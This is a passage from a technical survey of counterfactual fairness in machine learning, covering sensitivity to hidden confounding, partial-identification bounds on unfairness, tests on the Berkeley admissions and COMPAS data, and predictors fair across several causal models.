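A simple example suggests that the predictor should not have degraded at all. Suppose that G = A + ε_G and L = G + A + ε_L, where both noise terms have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises G by 1 and L by 2. An analyst who assumes independent noise gets the wrong equation for L,

$$L = 1.5\,G + 0.5\,A + \eta,$$

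because G now also stands in for part of ε_L. But this equation gives the right counterfactual, since changing A raises L by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The estimated noise η is the same in both worlds, so a predictor that uses it is exactly fair.

The same argument works for any correlation between −1 and 1. We can split ε_L into a multiple of ε_G and an independent remainder. Since ε_G is G − g(A), the fitted equation for L can absorb that multiple, provided it has a constant and linear terms in G and A. Models A and B then give the same fitted distribution and the same counterfactuals. The unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured presumably came from their penalty on large weights or from imperfect fitting, which would also explain why it appeared so suddenly.

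An earlier simulation had a similar result. In the master's dissertation *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, Ball (2018) added a hidden variable that affected four test scores and a university's admission score. When group membership did not affect the hidden variable, predictions became less accurate but no less fair.

When group membership did affect the hidden variable, the predictions could become very unfair. Suppose the variable is private schooling, which 25% of one group and 75% of the other receive, and which adds 10 points to a test score. The analyst's model subtracts 5 points, the average effect of group membership through schooling. But changing one person's group would change their score by 10 points if it changed their type of school and by 0 if it didn't, so the correction is right on average but wrong for each individual.

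### Whether fair predictors degrade less than standard ones

Another problem is that the comparison with ordinary regressions uses two different measures. Kilbertus and colleagues measured how much the fair predictor's output changes when a person's race changes, but for the regressions they measured how far the output lies from the fair predictor's output. In the red car example, a constant price cannot discriminate against anyone, but its average squared distance from the fair formula is 9, compared with only 4.5 for the race-blind regression, which does penalise group membership.

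Ball scored each predictor by dividing the total change in its predictions when people change group by the total change in their true outcomes. A score of 0 is perfectly fair, and a predictor that reproduces the existing disparity scores about 1. Ball simulated Black and White law students from an additive model fitted to the real records. The regression with race and sex scored 1.007, the regression without them 0.839, a predictor based on knowledge 0.013, and one based on noise terms 0.005. The knowledge model was wrong for these data, so its low score is reasonable evidence that a predictor can remain nearly fair when its model is somewhat misspecified. However, the simulation did not test the most important assumption, that changing race shifts every student's scores by the same amount, because the simulated data were built to satisfy it.

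We can test that assumption in the red car example by varying the cross-world correlation r, as in Silva's example. The table gives the average squared change in the price when a driver's group changes.

| Cross-world correlation r | Fair formula, 3X − 6A | Race-blind formula, 1.5X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.45 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11.25 |
| 0 | 18 | 13.5 |
| −1 | 36 | 18 |

The fair formula is less unfair than the race-blind one if r is above 1/3, and more unfair if r is below it. So the conclusion of Kilbertus and colleagues holds here for what are probably the plausible values of r, but it depends on r, which they did not vary. Their additive models all fix it at 1.

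### Wrong arrows in the causal graph

Kilbertus (2021) notes in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that unmeasured confounding is only one of many possible mistakes, and that the 2019 analysis still assumes the arrows between observed variables are correct. Ball's simulations also included wrong arrows.

Leaving out an arrow from the protected attribute was the most harmful of these errors. An insurer who wrongly believed that race has no effect on car colour would treat X itself as a fair input, so the supposedly fair predictor would be the race-blind formula, with its penalty of 3. Leaving out an arrow between two other variables made little difference, because the regression on A still removed the effect of group.

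Unnecessary arrows were mostly harmless in small models, but the unfairness became substantial in a chain of more than about five variables. The true effect of A on most of these variables was zero, but each estimate was slightly off, and the errors accumulated along the chain.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing a classifier when the causal graph is uncertain. The method infers causal graphs from many resampled versions of the data, fits a structural model to each graph, and reports how often the classifier's decisions switch when the protected attribute changes. The spread of these rates across graphs shows how much the audit depends on the choice of graph.

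In Valério and colleagues' simulation, telling the algorithm that A comes before the other variables reduced the average variance of a logistic regression's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding an arrow from A to one of the two features reduced it further, to 0.0001, and also lowered the measured unfairness. A narrow range can therefore result from a strong assumption as well as from good evidence. To isolate uncertainty about the graph, they calculate a single counterfactual for each person under each graph, so their ranges leave out uncertainty about cross-world dependence.

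### Hidden causes linked to the protected attribute

Correlated noise terms leave the protected attribute unconfounded, but Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden factors to link the attribute to the outcome, the mediators and the observed background variables Z. In their example, a model predicts prison sentences. Race is the protected attribute, criminal history is a mediator, and the hidden factors might include family background and housing.

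They do not analyse counterfactual fairness in the sense of Kusner and colleagues. They divide the disparity between groups into three path-specific effects:

- The direct effect is the change in the outcome if race changed but criminal history stayed as it was.
- The indirect effect is the change that comes through criminal history.
- The spurious effect is the part of the disparity that race does not cause, such as differences in background that are merely associated with it.

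A number Γ of at least 1 measures the strength of hidden confounding. For two groups, among people with the same Z, learning the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of belonging to a group by at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

Suppose that, among people with the same background, half belong to group 1, and 30% of group 1 have a previous conviction. Without confounding, 30% of all these people would have one if everyone belonged to group 1. If Γ = 2, the share among people who are actually in group 0 could be from 15% to 60%. Averaging this with the 30% for group 1 gives a range of 22.5% to 45% for everyone.

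Schröder and colleagues write each path-specific effect as a combination of quantities that the data determine and quantities that they can bound with a sensitivity model. They prove that the resulting bounds on the effect are as tight as the model allows. If the true confounding is no stronger than the model's limit, Γ, the true effect lies within these bounds.

Training a robust predictor means minimising the prediction error while keeping both limits of every effect within a tolerance set by the user. A prediction is a known function of group, background and mediators, so training needs a value of Γ only for the mediators. The table shows results, averaged over five training runs, for simulated data with a hidden factor linking the attribute and the outcome.

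| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair if there is no confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect comes from imposing any fairness constraint at all. The robust method mainly reduces the direct effect, from about 0.05 to about 0.01. The standard deviations across the five runs were 0.05 and 0.02, respectively, so the evidence for this advantage is only suggestive.

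They also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders in a US survey of prison inmates. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, and the survey covers only people in prison, so selection could also distort the results.

The method cannot certify that a prediction is counterfactually fair for an individual. A model that reverses people's ranks when their group changes leaves all three effects unchanged, even when Γ = 1. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concerns fairness between groups. They add that counterfactual fairness is never identifiable when there are mediators, even if the full structural causal model is known. It is not identifiable in that case if only the causal diagram is known,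 but a full model also includes the equations, which determine every counterfactual.

### Adding noise to the latent variables

The latent variables may also be wrong because a model has estimated them poorly. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* tests this by adding random errors to the latent variables before using them to calculate counterfactuals.

The method predicts a set of values, such as a range of grades, that should contain the true value 90% of the time. To make the set fair, it scores each candidate value under every version of the person, actual and counterfactual, and averages the scores. The researchers measure unfairness as the disparity between a person's two sets, which is one minus the ratio of the size of their intersection to the size of their union. A disparity of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

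| Data | Ordinary sets | Fair sets, exact counterfactuals | Fair sets, noisy counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 0.713 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Simulated classification | 0.642 | 0 | 0.259 |
| Law school grades | 0.405 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Professions from biographies | 0.199 | 0 | 0.109 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in the first three rows, where the simulated latent variables have a standard deviation of 1. The biographies have no known latent variables, so the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the numerical representation of each counterfactual text. Disparity always increased with noise, but the fair sets remained better than the ordinary ones at every noise level tried.

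The law school figure is low partly because the ranges are wide, at about 3.1 units on a scale where first-year grades have a standard deviation of roughly 1. A disparity of 0.029 corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 when a student's race changes, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary ranges. The "exact" counterfactuals for these students come from a fitted model, so the experiment measures the effect of departing from that model, not from the truth.

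Nothing an analyst can normally observe would have revealed the errors. On the law school data, the fair sets contained the true grade 90.0% of the time without noise and 89.9% with it, and their average length hardly changed.

Random noise is also a mild error, because it is unrelated to group. Suppose an insurer averages each driver's actual and counterfactual redness but estimates the effect of group on colour as 1.6 instead of 2. A driver with A = 1 and a redness of 2.5 gets a counterfactual value of 0.9 and an average of 1.7. In the counterfactual world where A = 0, the same driver has a redness of 0.5, a counterfactual value of 2.1 and an average of 1.3. This gap of 0.4 disadvantages every member of the group. Random errors of a similar size would favour some members and harm others, and would roughly cancel out across the group.

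### Choosing the sensitivity parameter

The parameter p cannot be estimated from the data because different values fit equally well. In the example with correlated noise, the equations L = G + A + ε_L with p = 0.5 and L = 1.5G + 0.5A + η with p = 0 produce the same distribution of records. Kilbertus and colleagues note that p can be estimated if the equations are linear and A affects L only through G, because A then serves as an instrument. Ignoring the correlation in that case would make the predictor unfair, because a regression of L on G alone cannot absorb it.

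An analyst can choose a value by comparing the hidden factor with measured ones. For example, they could leave out a measured variable, such as parents' income, see how much this changes the odds of belonging to each group, and argue that no hidden factor is likely to be more than, say, twice as strong. Schröder and colleagues think such arguments are often available, because social scientists understand many sources of bias well. The arguments depend on the claim that the important causes have already been measured.

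Another way is to raise the parameter until the conclusion changes, then ask experts whether confounding of that strength is believable. The analyst looks for the weakest confounding that would produce unacceptable unfairness if the predictor appears fair, or that could account for the unfairness if it appears unfair.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a test of whether unmeasured confounding could overturn a ruling of non-compliance. The test compares the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the estimated unfairness with a compliance threshold of 0.05. As the assumed confounding strength rose from 0 to 1.5, the lower end never fell below the threshold, and it was still about 0.21 at the maximum. In a separate analysis of a forbidden direct effect of sex, the lower bound stayed at or above 0.172 for every strength considered. Both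 results are therefore robust within the ranges tested, but relying on them requires an argument that real confounding is no stronger.

Cross-world correlation is harder to judge than confounding, because no measured variable shows the same person in two groups. An analyst might look at how well people keep their rank between two tests taken a year apart, but this is only an analogy. In the red car example, experts at least have a definite number to argue about, the breaking point of 1/3. An analyst who cannot defend any value can instead calculate bounds over all the models that fit the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does.

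## Bounds on unfairness when the latent variables are unknown

When every observed variable has only a few possible values, an analyst can bound unfairness without a sensitivity parameter. Group membership can then affect a person's record in only finitely many ways, so the analyst can search all the causal models that fit the data and report the smallest and largest unfairness among them.

### Response types

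The technique comes from *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994). A latent variable U may have infinitely many values, but each value turns the equation for X into a fixed function of X's causes. If A and X are each 0 or 1, there are four such functions. We can therefore replace U with a variable that records which of four response types a person has, without losing anything that affects a counterfactual. Balke and Pearl call this a response-function variable.

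Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady job (X = 1) and rejects everyone else, so the prediction equals X. In group 0, 60% have a steady job, and in group 1, 40% do. No hidden factor influences both group and employment. Let q be the share of people who would have a steady job whichever group they were in. The two employment rates and q then determine the shares who would have one only in group 0, only in group 1, or in neither.

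| Response type | X in group 0 | X in group 1 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in either group | 1 | 1 | q |
| Job only in group 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 − q |
| Job only in group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 − q |
| No job in either group | 0 | 0 | q |

No share can be negative, so q can be anything from 0 to 0.4. An applicant in group 0 who has a job belongs to one of the first two types. The probability that this applicant would also have had a job in group 1 is q/0.6, which is between 0 and 2/3. So at least a third of these applicants would have been refused a loan in group 1. Over both groups together, the decision would change for a share 1 − 2q of applicants, which is between 20% and 100%. The rule is certainly unfair, but the data do not determine how unfair it is. The minimum of 20% is the gap between the two approval rates, so a larger violation of demographic parity raises the minimum unfairness.

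If half of each group has a job, q can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the probability that someone with a job would keep it if their group were changed can be anything from 0 to 1. With q = 0.5, nobody's decision depends on their group, so the rule is counterfactually fair. With q = 0, everyone would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group. The same records fit both models, just as Silva's normal scores fit any cross-world correlation.

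An extra assumption can narrow the range to a single value. If moving from group 0 to group 1 never gets anyone a job, no one is of the third type, so in the first example q is 0.4 and the probability is exactly 2/3.

The range can also be narrow without such an assumption when outcomes are nearly certain. In Balke and Pearl's example, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Both missed last night's party. The probability that Bob would have come if Ann had been there is between 89% and 100%. It is 100% if Bob always does what Ann does unless he is angry with her, in which case he does the opposite, because his absence then shows that he was not angry.

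The lender's upper limit of 2/3 is valid only if there is no hidden confounding. If a hidden factor may influence both group and employment, data on the people in group 1 give no information about how the people in group 0 would have fared in group 1. The range is then 0 to 1, whatever the two rates are.

### Fair classifiers from simple bounds

In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) use bounds to build fair classifiers. They assume a known causal graph and no unmeasured confounding, and prove that the counterfactual prediction is unidentifiable exactly when the evidence about a person includes a descendant of A that influences the prediction.

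To bound the unfairness, they suppose that each such descendant would have taken the best value for the person, and then the worst. In the lender's case this gives a range of 0 to 1, because X could be 0 or 1 in the counterfactual world. The bounds are valid but too wide, because they don't depend on how common each value is in the other group.

The method takes any classifier's output and randomises some of its decisions. A linear programme, which optimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, chooses the probabilities to minimise errors while keeping both bounds on unfairness within a tolerance of 0.05 for every kind of person.

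If X is the only feature, this constraint requires every applicant's chance of approval to be within 0.05 of the chance of every applicant in the other group, whatever their X. The chances of two applicants in the same group can therefore differ by at most 0.1. With a tolerance of 0, the classifier would have to ignore X, just as it must to be fair under every model that fits the data.

Wu, Zhang and Wu compared their classifier with two of Kusner and colleagues' methods, one using only non-descendants (Level 1) and the other using additive noise terms (Level 3). The table shows the results for versions based on logistic regression.

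| Predictor | Accuracy, simulated data | Largest unfairness, simulated data | Accuracy, Adult income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 60.4% | 1.00 | 77.2% |
| Level 1 | 56.6% | 0 | 66.9% |
| Level 3 | 59.7% | 1.00 | 73.9% |
| Constrained by bounds | 62.5% | 0.049 | 69.5% |

On the Adult data, the method is 2.5 points more accurate than Level 1 and almost 8 points less accurate than the unconstrained classifier, roughly as expected for a classifier that can make only slight use of anything sex affects. On the simulated data, it is more accurate than even the unconstrained regression, presumably because, unlike logistic regression, it can set a separate probability for each combination of features.

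Wu, Zhang and Wu attribute the failure of Level 3 to the additive model. But all the variables in their experiments were binary, and additive noise makes little sense for a binary variable. The result is a reason to avoid additive models on such data, but it doesn't show how they perform on test scores. The Adult figures also call for some caution, because the researchers report 65,123 records and the dataset has only 48,842, so some people may appear twice.

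### The tightest possible bounds

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, replaced the best and worst cases with a search over response types. Let r be a combination of response types, one for each variable, and let P(r) be the unknown share of people who have it. For a person with the observed features o, the method solves

$$\min_{P(r)} \text{ or } \max_{P(r)} \;\; P(\hat{y}_{a'} \mid o) - P(\hat{y}_{a} \mid o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{r \text{ produces } v} P(r) = P(v) \;\text{ for every possible record } v,$$

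with all shares at least 0. The first term is the chance of a favourable prediction if the person belonged to the other group. Both terms are weighted sums of the unknown shares, so this is again a linear programme. The bounds are the tightest possible, because every causal model corresponds to some set of shares. For the lender, the method would return the correct upper limit of 2/3.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data without hidden confounding. The table shows how a change of group affects the probability of a favourable prediction for four kinds of people.

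| Kind of person | True effect | Bounds from Wu, Zhang and Wu | Tightest bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
| 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the tighter bounds prove that the predictor is fair to the second kind of person and unfair to the third, while the older bounds could not determine either case. The gain on the Adult data was smaller. The older bounds determined whether the predictor was fair to four of the eight kinds of people, and the tighter bounds did so for five.

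In another simulation, a hidden factor influenced all the variables. The true effects fell within the bounds for all four kinds of people, which Wu and colleagues take as validation. But each range was exactly 1 wide, so it would have contained the true effect whatever it was. For one kind of person, for example, the predictor's actual rate of favourable predictions was 0.455. The counterfactual rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bounds on the effect were −0.455 and 0.545.

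*PC-Fairness* can also bound the effect along selected causal paths. It leaves the construction of fair classifiers from the tighter bounds to future work.

#### The size of the problem

The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes has 16 types, and one with three has 256. The Berkeley admissions data, with sex, six departments and a decision, has 2 × 36 × 4,096 = 294,912 combinations of response types. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) shrinks the problem by merging combinations that produce the same record and the same answer to the counterfactual question. This leaves 60 unknowns for the direct effect of sex on admission without changing the bounds.

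The method needs only an order of the variables, which the question implies, rather than a full causal graph, but its bounds are wider as a result. An analyst who knows the graph may also want to assume that the latent variables behind different equations are independent. Their joint probabilities are then products of separate probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear, and researchers generally use approximations.

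### Sampling causal models instead of listing them

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim approximate the bounds by drawing random causal models that fit the data. They first prove that the latent variables need few values. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, there are 16 possible records, and each latent variable needs only 17 values, whereas there are 2 × 4 × 16 × 256 = 32,768 combinations of response types if each variable can depend on all the earlier ones. Seventeen values are enough because the model has to match only the 16 observed probabilities and one measure of unfairness. But nobody knows in advance which response types are needed, so the sampler has to vary the equations as well as the probabilities.

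The sampler starts with random equations and equally likely latent values, then repeats four steps:

1. For each person, draw a latent value from those that would produce the person's record under the current equations.
2. Draw new random equations and adjust them until they match the records and latent values.
3. Count how many people have each latent value and draw new probabilities. These come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares, which gives common values higher probabilities.
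4. Calculate the measure of unfairness under the resulting model.

Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds of each run, kept the next 4,000 and reported the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

#### Race and the COMPAS score

They then applied the method to COMPAS reoffending scores and reduced every variable to two values. Race was African-American or other, age was under or over 30, and a score above 5 counted as high.

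They inferred the causal graph using Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that finds possible graphs from data and allows for hidden common causes, and used background knowledge to settle the remaining arrows. In the final graph, race shares hidden causes with other variables but has no causal path to the score. Changing a person's race therefore cannot change their score, and the researchers conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

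This conclusion depends on whether the missing arrows were correctly left out. An illustrative diagram at the start of the same paper has an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because judges may treat the same conduct more strictly for defendants of a particular race. If that arrow belonged in the COMPAS graph and the criminal record affected the score, race would have a causal path to the score and the effect would no longer be zero by construction. The algorithm can average over several candidate graphs, but the paper uses only one for each protected attribute.

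They did find a large spurious effect, meaning a difference between groups that race does not cause, with a 95% interval of 0.235 to 0.277. This is the paper's most precise result, but it has little to do with partial identification. If race has no effect on the score, the spurious effect equals the observed gap between the groups, 0.254. The data determine that gap, so the interval's width reflects only sampling error and randomness in the algorithm.

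Rho and colleagues describe the effect as the increase in score that a person of another race would have seen if that person had been African-American, but under their own graph the score would have stayed the same. Their better argument is that spurious effects may still be unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and penalise it. That is a reason to use a measure other than counterfactual fairness, by which the effect here is zero.

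#### Age and sex

The intervals for age and sex are much wider, and some of those in the text differ from those in the paper's summary table.

| Effect on the chance of a high score | Interval in the text | Interval in the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Age, direct | −0.235 to 0.001 | 0.033 to 0.451 |
| Age, indirect | about −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.111 to −0.035 |
| Age, spurious | 0.42 wide | −0.261 to 0.316 (0.58 wide) |
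| Sex, indirect | −0.058 to 0.174 | −0.020 to 0.166 |
| Sex, spurious | −0.128 to 0.152 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

The signs in the first row are opposite because the text refers to younger people becoming older, whereas the table refers to people over 30 becoming younger. Both suggest that being older directly lowers the score, although the first interval just includes zero.

Other results are harder to reconcile. The estimated direct effect of becoming older for the population as a whole has a mostly positive interval, from −0.004 to 0.098. The table gives a negative indirect effect of becoming older, but the effect through prior charges is positive, at 0.051 to 0.243. These results could all be correct because they average over different people. Still, the abstract's claim that ageing has a negative direct effect looks less secure than it sounds.

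Counterfactual fairness concerns the total effect for people with a particular record. Among people under 30 with a misdemeanour charge and more than two prior charges, being older would have raised the chance of a high score by 0.03 to 0.37. The sampler did not converge for those with fewer prior charges. For women, the direction of the effect seems to depend on the record. Being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by 0.08 to 0.47 for a woman with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior charges, but lowered it by 0.02 to 0.41 for a woman with a felony charge and more than two prior charges.

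Part of the intervals' width comes from the sampler rather than from a lack of identification. The observed gap in high scores between people over and under 30 is −0.202. Any model that fits the data should closely reproduce this gap, but in the sampled models it ranges from −0.340 to −0.141. The other intervals for age probably contain similar errors.

#### How far the intervals depend on the prior

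An interval from a linear programme contains every value that fits the data, whereas a sampler's 95% interval contains the values that the prior distribution makes likely. Where the data are uninformative, they cannot correct the prior.

For the lender, suppose that half of each group has a job, the records are unlimited, and the prior for the four response types is a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter α for each type. The table gives the interval for the probability that an applicant in group 0 with a job would also have had one in group 1.

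| Prior parameter α | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| No prior, all models that fit | 0 to 1 |

The last two rows describe the same records. An auditor using α = 10 would conclude that the rule is neither perfectly fair nor extremely unfair, although the data are compatible with either.

Rho and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior with a small parameter and random equations, and report no results for other priors. They interpret a 95% interval as containing 95% of the models that could have generated the data, but this percentage is meaningful only relative to the prior, because there is no neutral way to count models. They also suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values. This approximation depends less on the prior, as long as the sampler runs long enough to reach the extreme models. With only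 a few variables, a linear programme finds the extremes directly.

### Testing for discrimination at Berkeley

Bounds can sometimes prove that a decision is unfair even when a latent variable confounds the data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* develops a test based on such bounds for the hypothesis that sex had no direct effect on admission.

The usual analysis compares men and women who applied to the same department. The statistician William Kruskal objected that this comparison can mislead if a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. The new test allows for such a factor, but it assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with the other variables and that the data have no selection bias.

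If sex has no direct effect, each applicant's latent variables settle whether a given department d would admit them, and the answer is the same for both sexes. The share of men who applied to d and got in can't exceed the share of all people whom d would admit. The share of women who applied to d and were unsuccessful can't exceed the share whom d would reject. These two limits add up to 1, so with A = 0 for men, A = 1 for women and Y = 1 for admission,

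$$P(D=d,\, Y=1 \mid A=0) + P(D=d,\, Y=0 \mid A=1) \;\le\; 1.$$

The same holds with the sexes swapped. Suppose 80% of each sex apply to one department, which admits 90% of the men and 40% of the women who apply. Then 0.72 of all the men apply there and are admitted, and 0.48 of all the women apply there and are rejected. These shares sum to 1.2, which is more than 1, so sex must have had a direct effect on admission, whatever the hidden factor was.

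The researchers prove that no stronger test is possible from the same data and assumptions. Any data that satisfy the inequalities fit some model in which sex has no direct effect. Passing the test does not establish fairness, so they call a pass "undecidable".

They applied the test to Berkeley's six largest departments. Starting from a flat prior, they drew a million distributions compatible with the records. None violated the inequalities, and changing the prior did not change this result.

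The test could not have detected discrimination here. The estimated sums were all below 0.4. For each department, the two sums add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. That total is therefore below 0.8, so no set of decisions could have pushed either sum above 1. Even a department that admitted every woman and rejected every man would have passed. The corresponding bounds on the direct effect in each department run from below −0.6 to above 0.6.

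Another dataset covers 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.6% of men and 3.7% of women graduated with distinction. The gap remains within academic fields, so the awards would be unfair if there were no hidden confounding. If there may be a hidden factor, whether they are unfair is again undecidable. The test was weak here too, because distinctions are so rare that a violation would require more than 93% of the women, or an even larger share of the men, to be in a single field.

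It is easier to show that data violate the basic version of counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that this version implies demographic parity even when a hidden factor affects both department choice and admission, so Berkeley's unequal admission rates still violate it.

Rossetto and Antonucci bound the direct effect for all six departments together. This effect is how much more likely women would be to get in than men if women applied to the departments they would have chosen as men. The standard causal model gives 0.043, a small advantage for women. If we assume only the order of the variables, the effect could be anything from −0.691 to 0.688. Adding constraints against hidden confounding narrows the range only to −0.489 to 0.637. The range stays wide because those constraints fix how people would fare under each intervention, while the effect depends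 on both a person's choice of department as a man and the same person's admission as a woman. The standard model links the two by assuming that the latent variables behind them are independent.

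## Fair predictors that need fewer assumptions about the latent variables

A predictor that must be fair under every model that fits the data can hardly use anything the protected attribute affects, as happened with the classifiers trained against bounds. A predictor based on a single fitted model is more accurate, but it relies on equations that nobody can check. An analyst can compromise by using fewer inputs or accepting a weaker fairness guarantee.

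### Using only what the protected attribute does not affect

The simplest option is Level 1, which discards A and everything it affects. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, note that this requires only a causal ordering of the variables but limits the available features. The resulting predictor is counterfactually fair whether or not people would keep their rank in another group.

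Race affects every feature the insurer has, so every driver would pay the same price. The average squared error would be 9, the full variance of accident rates, whereas 3X − 6A has no error. On the Adult data, Wu, Zhang and Wu found a loss of about ten percentage points of accuracy.

### Approximate fairness in several models

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) propose a method for cases where experts disagree about the causal model. The analyst lists the candidate models and trains one predictor to be roughly fair in all of them.

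Exact fairness under several causal models at once is usually too strict a requirement. Each model pairs people's records with different counterfactual records, and predictions must be equal within each pair, so with enough models only a constant predictor is fair under all of them. Two models can be enough if one of them gives every possible counterfactual record some probability.

Russell and colleagues therefore introduce two tolerances. A predictor f satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness in a model if, for every x, a and a′,

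$$P\big(|f(X_a, a) - f(X_{a'}, a')| \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, X=x, A=a\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A change of group may alter the prediction by up to ε, and by more than ε with probability at most δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the prediction must stay the same with probability one, which is the strict version of counterfactual fairness.

With two groups and a single counterfactual record per person in each model, training minimises

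$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i,a_i),y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\Big\{0,\; \big|f(x_i,a_i)-f(x_i^{(j)},a_i')\big|-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The loss ℓ measures prediction error, and x_i^{(j)} is person i's counterfactual record under model j. If a model gives a distribution of counterfactual records, the penalty averages over draws from that distribution. The analyst tries different weights λ and keeps the smallest that meets the desired tolerances. The finished predictor takes only x and a as input, so nobody has to infer latent variables for new applicants.

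#### What a tolerance costs the insurer

Suppose the insurer lists two models, the original and the one that reverses everyone's rank, and considers formulas of the form b(X − 2A). Such a formula is exactly fair in the original model. In the reversed model, changing a person's group changes the prediction from bU to −bU, a difference of 2b|U|.

To keep this change within ε for 95% of drivers, b can be at most ε/3.92. With a tolerance of 1, b can be at most 0.26, and the average squared error is 7.5, not much better than the 9 for a flat price. Even with a tolerance of 3, the standard deviation of accident rates, the error is 5. The method is therefore most useful when the candidate models roughly agree about people's counterfactuals.

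#### The experiments

Russell and colleagues tested the method on Black and White law students, using the additive model and the knowledge model from the original counterfactual fairness paper. They required the tolerances to hold for 95% of individuals in both models. As they reduced ε, the error rose steadily from near that of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a constant one.

Russell and colleagues also predicted reoffending with the COMPAS data, using two models. The models have the same variables, including latent "juvenile criminality" and "adult criminality", but differ in some of their arrows. For small δ, both logistic regression and a neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant predictor. As ε increased, their accuracy approached that of unconstrained classifiers. The paper reports these accuracy results only as graphs.

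Some settings are lenient. With δ = 0.5, for example, a person's prediction may change by more than ε half the time. The lists are also narrow, since all four models assume latent variables that are independent of race and none reverses people's ranks. The guarantee covers only the listed models, so the results show that one predictor can meet the fairness criterion under models that disagree about arrows or about how to divide scores into knowledge and noise. They do not show this for models that disagree about cross-world dependence.

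Russell and colleagues considered building a separate fair predictor for each model and averaging them, weighted by each model's probability. They rejected this because the averaged predictor may be seriously unfair in one or even all of the models, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

### Effects on groups

Another option is to stop making claims about individuals. Loftus and colleagues describe a criterion that requires only that an intervention on A leave the distribution of predictions unchanged:

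$$P\big(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a)\big) = P\big(\hat{Y} \mid do(A=a')\big).$$

The notation do(A = a) means setting A to a for everyone. If the price is bX + cA, changing the group changes the average price by 2b + c, so c must equal −2b to meet the criterion. The most accurate formula that meets it is 3X − 6A, as before. The insurer uses the same formula but makes a weaker claim, which is true in both the original and the reversed model. If there is no confounding, the records are enough to check this claim.

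The smaller claim may not be the one people care about, since it is also true of the coin-flip predictor, which reverses everyone's result when their group changes. Loftus and colleagues add that requiring equality among people with the same X does not help if A affects X, because this requirement compares different people.

### Effects along particular paths

Sometimes only part of the effect of A seems unfair. For instance, an employer may use qualifications that differ between men and women, but may not consider sex itself. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along forbidden causal paths.

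For the direct path, the relevant quantity is the natural direct effect,

$$E\big[Y(1, M(0))\big] - E\big[Y(0, M(0))\big].$$

M is a mediator, such as qualifications, and M(0) is the value it would take if A were 0. The effect compares people's outcomes under the two values of A while holding the mediator at M(0).

To calculate this from data, Nabi and Shpitser assume no hidden confounding and that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) given the background variables. The independence assumption is untestable because it links an outcome in one world to a mediator in another. But it is weaker than a full set of structural equations because it does not specify how M(0) and M(1) are related for the same person.

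In the biased executive's company, salary is Y = A + X + U₂, where X is performance and A = 1 for men. On average, being a man raises salary by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through performance. Both averages stay the same if we reverse men's ranks in performance, so we can detect the executive's bias from the records even though we can't determine from them whether the salaries are counterfactually fair.

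#### Building a predictor from a path-specific effect

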